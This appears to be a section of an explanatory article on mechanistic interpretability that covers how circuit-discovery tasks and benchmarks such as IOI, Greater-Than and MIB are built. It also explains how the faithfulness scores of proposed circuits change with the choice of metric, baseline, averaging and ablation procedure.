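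Filtering out prompts that the model gets wrong can also undo the balance. Suppose the context adds only 0.5 to the score for the right name, and the model favours "Mary" by 1.0. The scores are 1.5 when Mary is right and −0.5 when John is right. Removing failed prompts individually leaves only those with "Mary" as the answer, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by keeping a pair only if the model gets both prompts right. But this rule removes every pair in which preference outweighs context, so the remaining pairs make preferences look weaker than they are.

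The filter should also match the metric. Requiring Llama-3.1 8B to generate the right name would discard about 30% of MIB's IOI prompts, while requiring a positive logit difference would discard almost none. Researchers should report how many prompts the filter removed and whether the result changes without it.

### When preferences don't cancel

The cancellation is exact only if the model's preference and the effect of context add. Suppose the context adds 4.0 when Mary is right but only 2.0 when John is right, and the model's preference for "Mary" is 1.0. The scores are 5.0 and 1.0. Their mean is still 3.0, but half the gap is now 2.0, twice the actual preference. Two scores aren't enough to determine three unknowns, so a researcher with only this pair can't tell a strong preference from a context effect that depends on the name.

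Real models are unlikely to be perfectly additive. Final layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that varies between prompts, so a head that writes the same vector each time may contribute 0.50 on one prompt and −0.45 on its partner. The negative name movers also introduce error because they respond to whichever name earlier heads have promoted.

Balancing the prompts removes a constant preference from the mean logit difference but not from the mean probability. With logit differences of 4.0 and 2.0, a model limited to the two names would choose the right one with probabilities of 98.2% and 88.1%, which average 93.1%. The mean logit difference, 3.0, corresponds to a probability of 95.3%.

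A correct average can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 2.0 on a pair of prompts, and a proposed circuit scores 6.0 and 0.0. Both means are 3.0, so the circuit appears to match the model exactly, although it is off by 2.0 on each prompt and has tripled the preference. Comparing half the gap between the two scores, as well as the mean, would expose the error.

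Ahmad and colleagues found that differences between the two halves of their pairs mattered. They modelled each component's effect on the verdict as a linear function of the strength of an earlier signal. Giving true and false statements separate baselines raised the median share of variance explained from 50–76%, depending on the model, to 82–91%. With a single baseline, the fit failed to predict new results for one of the four models.

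Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in the published IOI circuit. They expressed the circuit's logit difference on each prompt as a percentage of the full model's. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Prompts like those about Lisa and Katie may explain some of these extremes, since a circuit with a logit difference of 1.0 where the full model's is 0.01 scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average, because overshoots on some prompts can offset wrong answers on others.

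## How do other tasks and benchmark suites adapt the design?

IOI is convenient because the prompt contains one right answer and one obvious wrong one, each a single token. Few other behaviours have prompts like this, so researchers change the corruption, the metric or both. Hanna and colleagues ran the first six tasks in the table on GPT-2 small in 2024, and the table lists the model's mean score on clean and corrupted prompts for each. The docstring task uses a much smaller model.

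| Task | Clean prompt (answer) | Corrupted prompt | Metric | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | A third person gives the milk | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 to 99) | The war starts in 1701 | Probability of valid years minus invalid ones | 0.81 | −0.46 |
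| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are, have) | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus verbs that don't | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | "The man said that" | Logit of "she" minus logit of "he" | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | "Brasilia, the capital of" | Logit of "Albania" minus logit of "Brazil" | 6.12 | −6.72 |
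| Hypernyms (names of categories) | "diamonds, and other" (gems, gemstones) | "cars, and other" | Probability of right categories minus wrong ones | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Docstrings | Third parameter line of a Python docstring (shape) | Random argument names | Logit of the right argument minus the highest wrong one | 0.5 | – |

Every score is measured against the clean prompt's answer. Logit differences have no upper limit, while probability differences lie between −1 and 1, so scores from tasks with different metrics are not comparable.

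### Comparing years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) filled a single sentence template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1741 into "17" and "41", but keeps a common year such as 1700 as one token. Ordinary text therefore never trains the model to predict "00" after "17", so they excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the first and last remaining year of each century so that every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid answer.

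For a start year ending in YY, the metric is

probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p(y) − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p(y)

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. But a model that always answered "99" would score 100% regardless of the start year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure, so its predictions depend on the start year.

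The corruption changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 41 then promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong for the original prompt. This corruption is probably much stronger for some start years than for others. GPT-2 small tends to predict years within the first 15 to 20 after the start, so when the start year is 1701 it should mostly predict years up to about 1720. All of those are invalid for a war that began in 1741, but most are valid for one that began in 1705.

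The greater-than task complements IOI because it depends more clearly on MLP layers. In the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found, seven attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years.

Other tasks with many right answers can use the same kind of metric if the dataset lists the answers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) lists them for Greater-Than. Its entry for demonstrations that began in 1363 contains the clean and corrupted prompts, the 36 valid endings and the 64 invalid ones.

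### Verbs and categories

For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences with varied structures from an existing dataset. Many verbs can follow "The keys on the cabinet", so a single pair of logits isn't enough, and the metric is instead the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus that of verbs that don't. The mean difference is only 0.16, partly because the sentence can continue with something other than a verb. As with names in IOI, a component that only makes verbs more likely also raises this difference.

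The hypernym prompts use the wording "and other" because category names often follow it in ordinary text, which helps bring out what a weak model has learned. The corrupted score is much closer to zero than the clean one, probably because Hanna and colleagues kept only prompts with a clean score of at least 0.1.

### Gender bias and capitals

In the gender-bias task, the stereotyped pronoun counts as the correct answer. For a profession stereotyped as male, the metric is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", and the corrupted prompt replaces the profession with "woman".

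The word "man" determines the pronoun far more firmly than "nurse" does, so the corrupted score is much further from zero than the clean one. This affects any result reported as a share of the gap between them. A circuit with a logit difference of zero has no preference for either pronoun, yet it has recovered

(0 + 3.22) / (0.88 + 3.22) = 79%

of the gap. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85%, which here means a logit difference of only 0.27, less than a third of the model's original bias. A high percentage on this task can therefore leave most of the stereotype unexplained.

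The capital task doesn't have this problem, because "Tirana" and "Brasilia" each point to one country about equally strongly. A circuit with no preference between Albania and Brazil recovers 52% of the gap. Unlike in IOI, the wrong answer comes from the corrupted prompt and doesn't appear in the clean one. The dataset has only 190 examples because the number of countries is limited.

### Docstrings

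Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how a small model completes a function's documentation. Suppose the function's arguments are `files`, `obj`, `state`, `size`, `shape` and `option`, and the docstring has already described `state` and `size`. The next argument it describes should be `shape`.

A model could predict the right argument in several ways. It could find "size" in the definition and copy the argument after it, count the lines of the docstring, or rule out arguments that have already appeared twice. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to study the first method, so they added arguments to the definition that make the other two give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56% on these prompts.

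They used three corruptions, each removing a different piece of information:

- Replacing the answer in the definition revealed heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy it to the end of the prompt.
- Replacing the two arguments before it in the definition also revealed heads 1.4 and 2.0, which pass information about an argument to the position of the next one.
- Replacing the arguments in the docstring showed that head 1.4 also reads the argument described most recently.

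The metric compared the logit of the right argument with the highest logit among the wrong ones, which was selected again in each run. A positive score therefore means that the right argument has a higher logit than every wrong one. However, the wrong argument used in the comparison can differ between runs, so a change in the score can have more than one explanation.

The docstring circuit is less useful as a reference for scoring discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it as 37 edges and measured a mean logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the reference circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on only 34% of prompts. Circuits of the same size from three automated methods agreed with the model slightly more often, up to 37%. A method that finds a different circuit from the reference may therefore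 have found a better one.

### The materials in MIB

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB so that researchers could compare methods on the same prompts, counterfactuals and models. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, the four-choice colour questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into easy and harder parts. The table gives one counterfactual for each task.

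| Task | Example (answer) | Counterfactual (answer) | Training | Validation | Each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick offers a nail to (John) | Bob offers the nail (none) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic: addition / subtraction | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" (91) | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" (71) | 34,400 / 17,400 | 4,920 / 2,484 | 4,920 / 2,484 |
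| Colour questions | "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" (D) | "Pink" moves to option C (C) | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC: easy / challenge | "How does a tiger get stripes?" (D, from its parents) | The same options in another order (B) | 2,251 / 1,119 | 570 / 299 | 1,188 / 586 |

Each task has public and private test sets of the same size. Researchers can test their methods freely on the public set but have to submit their circuits or edge scores for evaluation on the private one. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places among the four sets without overlap.

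Every prompt has several fixed counterfactuals: eight for IOI, seven for arithmetic, nine for the colour questions and four for ARC. Some isolate a single step. For example, changing 27 + 64 to 21 + 60 keeps the tens digits but removes the need to carry a one.

Two studies can use the same dataset and still run different experiments if they choose different counterfactuals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes its IOI prompts from MIB but swaps the two people's roles, which reverses the answer, instead of introducing a third name. Papers therefore need to report both the dataset and the counterfactual they used.

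### Which models can take which tests

The benchmark uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. For circuit discovery, Mueller and colleagues add a fifth model that they trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

GPT-2 small can do only one of the four tasks. It gets 30% of the 50 colour questions right when only the four options count, which is within the range of chance for a set that size. It gets 23% right on each part of ARC. When it has to generate the answer, it gets none of the additions and 9% of the subtractions right.

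A discovery method would still return a circuit for these tasks, because it can rank edges whether or not the model answers correctly. The ranking would reflect guessing, or perhaps a preference for one letter. The scores would also be unstable, since a model whose output doesn't depend on the question has nearly the same logit difference on both prompts.

Random letters cause problems for Qwen on the colour questions, and they are no better as a counterfactual on ARC. On the easy questions, Qwen's accuracy stays at 73% when the options change order but falls to 26% when random letters replace A to D. Patching between the original and random-letter versions would then partly show why Qwen does worse with random letters.

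Tokenisation rules out other combinations. Llama and GPT-2 treat a number such as 91 as one token, but Gemma and Qwen split it into "9" and "1". For Gemma and Qwen, a logit difference at the next token can't separate 91 from 98 because both start with "9". The same problem arises with two countries whose names begin with the same token. Operands with different numbers of digits would also misalign the tokens of the two prompts.

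Mueller and colleagues therefore leave Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits, although Gemma gets 74% of additions right when it can generate the whole answer. GPT-2 small has suitable tokens but can't do the arithmetic, so only Llama remains of the four models. Researchers can use its arithmetic results to compare discovery methods, but can't tell from them whether the comparison would hold in another model.

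### A task for newer models

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) built a task on animacy, the distinction between living or intentional beings and other things. They designed it for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-2 small as a baseline. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by something like a light or an explosion.

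BLiMP, a collection of linguistic minimal pairs, already had sentences about animacy, but they weren't suitable for patching. One pair ends "respected by some waitresses" and "respected by some picture". The sentences differ only in the last word, the one the model should predict. Without that word the two prompts are identical, so patching between them does nothing. Punzo and colleagues moved the contrast to the verb, which the model reads before it has to answer.

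GPT-5.4 generated the vocabulary, which was checked by hand and combined into 20,000 prompt pairs. Another model rated whether each prompt made sense, and 16,305 pairs passed. Requiring the changing noun and verb to be single tokens in all four models left 9,532 pairs.

Like IOI, the design uses a fixed template and pairs of prompts that have equal length and differ by one word. The main difference is the metric, because no single noun is correct. Punzo and colleagues took the mean logit of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the mean logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. Adding a constant to every logit leaves this score unchanged, and no single pair of words determines the result. But "lawyer" counts as much as "captain" after "The ship was maneuvered by the", so a positive score doesn't mean the model would write a noun for a person. Hanna and colleagues had considered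 a difference of means in 2024 and called it "not entirely satisfying".

A model passes a pair if the score is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. GPT-2 small passed 49.5% of pairs, Llama 49.7%, Gemma 45.9% and Qwen 45.1%. Surprisingly, the newer and much larger models did no better. The rule may be part of the reason, because a pair fails whenever a model's general preference for people or things outweighs the effect of the verb. Punzo and colleagues give 25% as the random baseline, since both signs must be right, but a model unaffected by the verb would score both prompts the same and pass none.

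The circuit search used only prompt pairs that the model passed. Recovering 85% of the gap between the two prompts required 1.74% of the connections between components in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. Replacing the 20 highest-ranked connections with their values from the other prompt left less than a tenth of the gap in every model. So a few connections are essential, but the whole behaviour is spread more widely than IOI or Greater-Than.

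The circuits' performance also depended on the wording of the prompts. On BLiMP's sentences, with named people or things as the answers, the circuits produced the right kind of answer on 5% to 52% of prompts, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

### Templates or realistic text?

The most controlled tasks use artificial token sequences instead of real sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a model five arbitrary tokens, a target, ten filler tokens and then the same five tokens again. The model should then predict the target. The corrupted version replaces the second group of five with other tokens that are about equally common. Because the sequences don't have to make sense, researchers can generate as many matched pairs as they need. But the task tests only whether a model can continue a repeated sequence, and ordinary text rarely resembles these sequences.

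Templates can also handle some forms of reasoning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses logical expressions in which a small change, such as replacing "or" with "and", reverses the truth value. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) builds separate pairs for each part of a reasoning trace, such as choosing a premise. It changes a fact or a rule but keeps the format and length the same.

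ARC's questions are more realistic and share no template, so Mueller and colleagues could not swap words automatically as they did in the colour questions. They changed only the order of the options and the symbols that label them. The question text comes first and is the same in both prompts, so patching can't reveal what the model works out while reading it. The experiment can reveal how the model processes the options and finds the right letter, but a circuit for ARC is not necessarily a circuit for scientific knowledge.

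A better counterfactual would change the question but keep the same four options. Replacing "stripes" with "energy" makes "from its food" the right answer. Someone has to write each new question separately and check that it makes sense, has one right answer and is the same length as the original. Software such as the library by Seth and colleagues can turn a structured dataset into a circuit discovery task without custom code for each dataset, but the researcher still has to decide which difference to study.

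Language models could write the first drafts, as GPT-5.4 did with the vocabulary for the animacy study, where 48% of the pairs passed the checks on meaning and tokens. At that rate, one attempt for each of ARC's roughly 7,800 questions would give about 3,700 usable pairs, though free-form questions would probably fail more often than pairs built from a fixed template.

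## How is a circuit's faithfulness scored, and how far does the score depend on the procedure?

Once a task has prompts and a metric, a researcher can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. In their 2022 study of IOI, Wang and colleagues judged circuits by their faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later papers mostly report some form of faithfulness, usually as a ratio or percentage. The score can change a great deal with the details of the test, even when the circuit, model and task stay the same.

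### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when the experimenter knocks out everything outside circuit C, and let F(M) be the mean logit difference of the full model M. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13%. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

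A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Either can do the task alone, as in an OR gate. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 if at least one circuit works and 0 if neither does. C₁ alone scores 3.5, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful even though it is only half of the mechanism.

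The completeness criterion compares the circuit with the model after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where ∖ K means that the experimenter also knocks out K. In the example, let both C and K be C₁. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, but the full model still has C₂ and scores 3.5. The incompleteness score is 3.5, so C₁ fails.

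Minimality requires every component v of the circuit to contribute something. For each v, there must be a set K of other components in the circuit for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. K is needed because redundancy can hide what v does. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing, since C₂ still works. But once C₂ is out of the way, removing the same component lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.

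### How the IOI circuit performed

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search that built up K one node at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The random and class-based removals gave only small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

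For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for every head. The smallest effect was about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04 logits. This rules out heads that do nothing, but the test is weak, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

They also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and some of the other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone, even though they knew it was missing parts. Random and class-based removals showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits, which showed that both were incomplete but not which was better.

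### Weaknesses of the criteria

When K is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that an unfaithful circuit is therefore always incomplete, even if nothing is missing from it. In one of the paper's toy models, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit made of A and the +1 node gives the wrong output because nothing cancels the +1. It counts as incomplete, although removing the +1 node would make it complete.

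The same model shows a problem with minimality. A circuit with all three nodes counts as minimal, because removing either constant node spoils the output. But removing both changes nothing, so A alone is a smaller circuit that works just as well. If the researcher treated the two constant nodes as one, the test would show that it was unnecessary, so the result depends on how finely the model is divided. Niels and Iván suggest also testing groups of components, which would again mean searching a very large number of subsets.

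Chen and colleagues, who note that testing too few subsets can give unreliable results, avoid the search over subsets by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how much the behaviour changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since none of the behaviour should survive without it. In the example with two identical circuits, C₁ correctly fails this kind of test because C₂ still produces the behaviour after C₁ is removed.

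But removing the whole circuit can fail to reveal a backup that depends on another part of the circuit. Suppose component X feeds both B₁ and B₂, and either can produce the answer. A circuit of X and B₁ is faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour because B₂ no longer gets anything from X. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it omits B₂. The original completeness test detects the omission if K is B₁ alone. The IOI circuit has roughly this structure, with the S-inhibition heads as X, the name movers as B₁ and their backups as B₂.

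*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find such backups automatically. It added eight heads to an IOI circuit that had no backup heads, without using the published list, and the incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A rule that chose heads with large effects in general lowered the score further, to 0.18. But knocking out those heads was much less like knocking out the published backups, so the lower score did not mean that the rule had found the right heads.

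*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests. An ideal circuit should match the model's performance and have no redundant edges, and removing it should eliminate the model's ability to do the task. The paper tested four circuits that researchers had found in transformers. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed two of the three tests, and the docstring circuit passed the test for having no redundant edges.

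These completeness tests are harder to run and interpret than a faithfulness test, which may explain why papers report them less often. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete, but they considered random ablations demanding to run and did not know how to choose sensible ones. They note that many different circuits can be equally faithful, but few should be both faithful and complete.

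### Turning the gap into a percentage

A gap of 0.46 logits is hard to compare with a gap in probability on another task. Hanna and colleagues therefore rescale the circuit's score m using the full model's scores on the clean prompts, b, and on the corrupted prompts, b′:

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

The result is 1 if the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts and 0 if it does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues use the same formula, but their baseline is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. The two baselines are the same if the ablation uses activations from the corrupted prompts, but they can differ with zero or mean ablation. Wang and colleagues got the 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing its logit difference by the full model's, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

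As with the effect of a single patch, the percentage depends on the baseline. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on the clean prompts and the circuit scores 1.75. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer and the model scores −3.5 on them, the range is 7. The circuit loses a quarter of that range, so its faithfulness is 75%. If the corrupted prompts only remove the preference and the model scores 0, the range is 3.5, and the same circuit loses half of it and gets 50%.

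A circuit needs a logit difference of 2.45 with the first baseline, but 2.98 with the second, to reach the 85% faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues aim for. Reporting the clean, corrupted and circuit scores alongside the percentage would let readers see this difference.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

A score above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 attention heads did better than the intact model because many of the heads outside it reduced the model's performance. Random sets of the same size did far worse. This comparison matters because an earlier, smaller set of named heads had done no better than a random set.

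Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the components that help with a task, and finding every component that affects it, for better or worse. A score of 1.2 is better than 1.0 for the first goal but worse for the second. MIB therefore uses separate scores, CPR for the first goal and CMD for the second.

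*Query Circuits* (2025) uses a single score for how closely a circuit matches the model:

NDF = 1 − min( |b − m| / |b − b′|, 1 )

Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF) gives circuits with normalised scores of 0.8 and 1.2 the same value, 0.8, because each is 0.2 away from the full model's score of 1. NDF always lies between 0 and 1, but this loses some information. A circuit that matches the corrupted baseline gets 0, and so does one that does much worse or one with a normalised score of 2.

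A normalised score below 0 means the circuit does worse than the corrupted baseline. Seth and colleagues report a score of −0.35 for an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2 1B, made of individual neurons and single channels of attention heads. The full model's logit difference was 1.69, while the circuit's was −0.57 under zero ablation, so the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Clipping the score to the range from 0 to 1 would have changed it to 0 and hidden this reversal. Their CircuitKIT library therefore leaves scores unclipped by default. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, likewise leaves scores above 100% unclipped and calls them overshoot.

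CircuitKIT also marks a score as invalid if the clean and corrupted values are nearly equal or in the wrong order. If the clean value is 0.2 and the corrupted value is 0.1, a circuit that scores 0.3 is only 0.1 logits away from the full model, but its normalised score is 200%. If the clean value is 1 and the corrupted value is 2, a circuit that scores 0 gets (0 − 2) / (1 − 2), which is also 200%, and a worse circuit would get an even higher percentage. In either case, no circuit could get a meaningful score, so the researcher has to change the prompts or the metric.

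### Averaging before or after dividing

Researchers usually test a circuit on many prompts and combine the results into one score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, instead computes a percentage for each prompt and averages the percentages. The two methods can give very different results, even with only two prompts.

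| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 400% |
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.00 | 245% |

Dividing the circuit's mean logit difference by the full model's gives 98%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives 245%. The circuit's errors on the two prompts are similar, at 0.4 and 0.3 logits, but the second is far larger as a percentage because the full model's logit difference on that prompt is so small.

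The ratio of means is an average of the percentages, weighted by the full model's logit differences. In the example, the first prompt gets 98% of the weight. A mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, so a prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result.

Miller and colleagues consider the mean of ratios more natural. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* favours the ratio of means, because discovery algorithms also add up each edge's effects over all prompts before choosing edges. It attributes very bad scores on prompts where the full model's effect is small to the metric rather than to a major defect in the circuit. This argument seems the better one for a task like IOI.

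But the ratio of means can also fail if the model's logit differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose they are 1.1 and −0.9 on two prompts, and the circuit gives 1.0 on both. The ratio of means is 1.0 / 0.1, or 1,000%, while the mean of ratios is −10%. A reader couldn't tell from either number that the circuit nearly matches the model on the first prompt and has the opposite sign on the second. Miller and colleagues give a more extreme example. IOI mostly avoids the problem because GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts.

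The choice of averaging method can affect which circuit a researcher selects. *The Validation Gap* starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. If faithfulness is calculated as a mean of ratios, a few prompts with small denominators could determine where that search stops.

### Six choices in an ablation test

In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes in any ablation test of a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination. The table lists the options for each choice and shows which were used in the original test of the IOI circuit and in ACDC, the automated discovery method from 2023.

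| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, noise | Mean | Value on another prompt |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific | All |
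| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted run | Damage | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The direction and the set combine to give four different tests:

| Run | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour remains |
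| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

Researchers have measured how closely a circuit matches the full model either by ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run or by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. These methods are not equivalent, because when the circuit is restored in a corrupted run, clean information can leave it and reach the output through edges outside the circuit. Corrupting all of those edges in a clean run prevents this.

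### What changed the score of the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues then retested the published IOI circuit, varying several of these choices as well as the prompts and the averaging method. The table shows the direction of each effect.

| Change in procedure | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of nodes | Higher |
| Using values from single prompts instead of means | Lower |
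| Ablating at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Testing on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Computing the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Averaging percentages instead of logit differences | Higher |

#### Edges and nodes

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating the nodes outside it. This leaves all the connections between the circuit's 26 heads in place, including some that are not part of the published circuit, such as the direct edges from the previous token heads to the name movers.

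In a post about their results, Miller and colleagues report an average score close to 150% with edge ablation at the specified token positions. This version of the test best matches the original claim about the circuit, and the result suggests a worse fit, since overshooting the full model by 50% is a larger error than falling short by 13%.

#### Means and single prompts

The original test replaced each head's output with its mean over ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names. Using the output from a single ABC prompt instead gave lower scores, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. Hanna and colleagues, who ablate edges, expect means and single prompts to give similar results. The edge results for IOI are compatible with this, but in the docstring circuit, ablating edges with means gave much higher scores than single prompts did.

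One reason for such differences is that running a model on average activations isn't the same as averaging its results over many runs. Suppose a later component outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The head being ablated sends it 0 on half of the corrupted prompts and 2 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces these values with their average, 1, so the component outputs 0. If the head's value is instead taken from one corrupted prompt at a time, the component outputs 0 or 1 equally often, for an average of 0.5.

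Replacing activations with values from a single prompt can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit from Pythia 2.8B for naming which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, accuracy fell to about 33%, or chance. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt, it fell to 0%, because that prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% in this test. Its discoverers wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute their claim, but it shows how much the score can depend on the replacement values.

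#### The number of prompts behind the mean

The circuit's score rose as Miller and colleagues used more ABC prompts to compute the means. They say that the original test used about seven per template, and that about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. In their post, they suggest that a mean over so few prompts still contains some information about particular names, which pushes the model towards wrong answers. Averaging over many prompts removes more of that information.

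The small number may have been an accident. The public code for the IOI experiments divides the requested number of prompts among 15 templates, so a request for 100 prompts gives each template fewer than seven. Miller and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used the same code. If so, part of the 13% shortfall reflects noisy means rather than missing heads.

#### The spread across prompts

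Even with a fixed procedure, mismatches on single prompts are common. Only a few prompts had scores close to 100%, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked specifically for the worst cases. They replaced the activations outside three published circuits with values from other prompts and searched for the inputs with the largest KL divergence between circuit and model. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their original tasks.

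#### The docstring circuit

The docstring circuit's score also depends on the procedure. In the original test, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. That test ablated nodes and ignored token positions, although the circuit's description specifies both edges and positions. When Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, the score fell sharply. They conclude that the circuit's heads are probably also important at positions the description leaves out.

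### Patching and zero ablation in newer models

In 2026, Seth and colleagues also found that the score depends on the type of ablation. They used one discovery method to find IOI circuits in six models and scored each circuit twice, once by patching the rest of the model with activations from the corrupted prompt and once by zero ablation.

| Model | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
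| Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All six circuits score almost perfectly under patching. Under zero ablation, the Gemma circuit recovers less than a quarter of the behaviour, while the Phi-2 circuit recovers all of it. The circuits are also large. The Llama circuit keeps 371 of 528 components, so a perfect patching score doesn't show that the behaviour depends on a small part of the model. The Gemma circuit beat a random set of components of the same size by a factor of only 1.2.

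The type of ablation can also change which discovery method looks better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one method's circuit scored 1.00 with patching and 0.22 with zero ablation, while another's scored 0.89 with patching and 1.00 with zero ablation.

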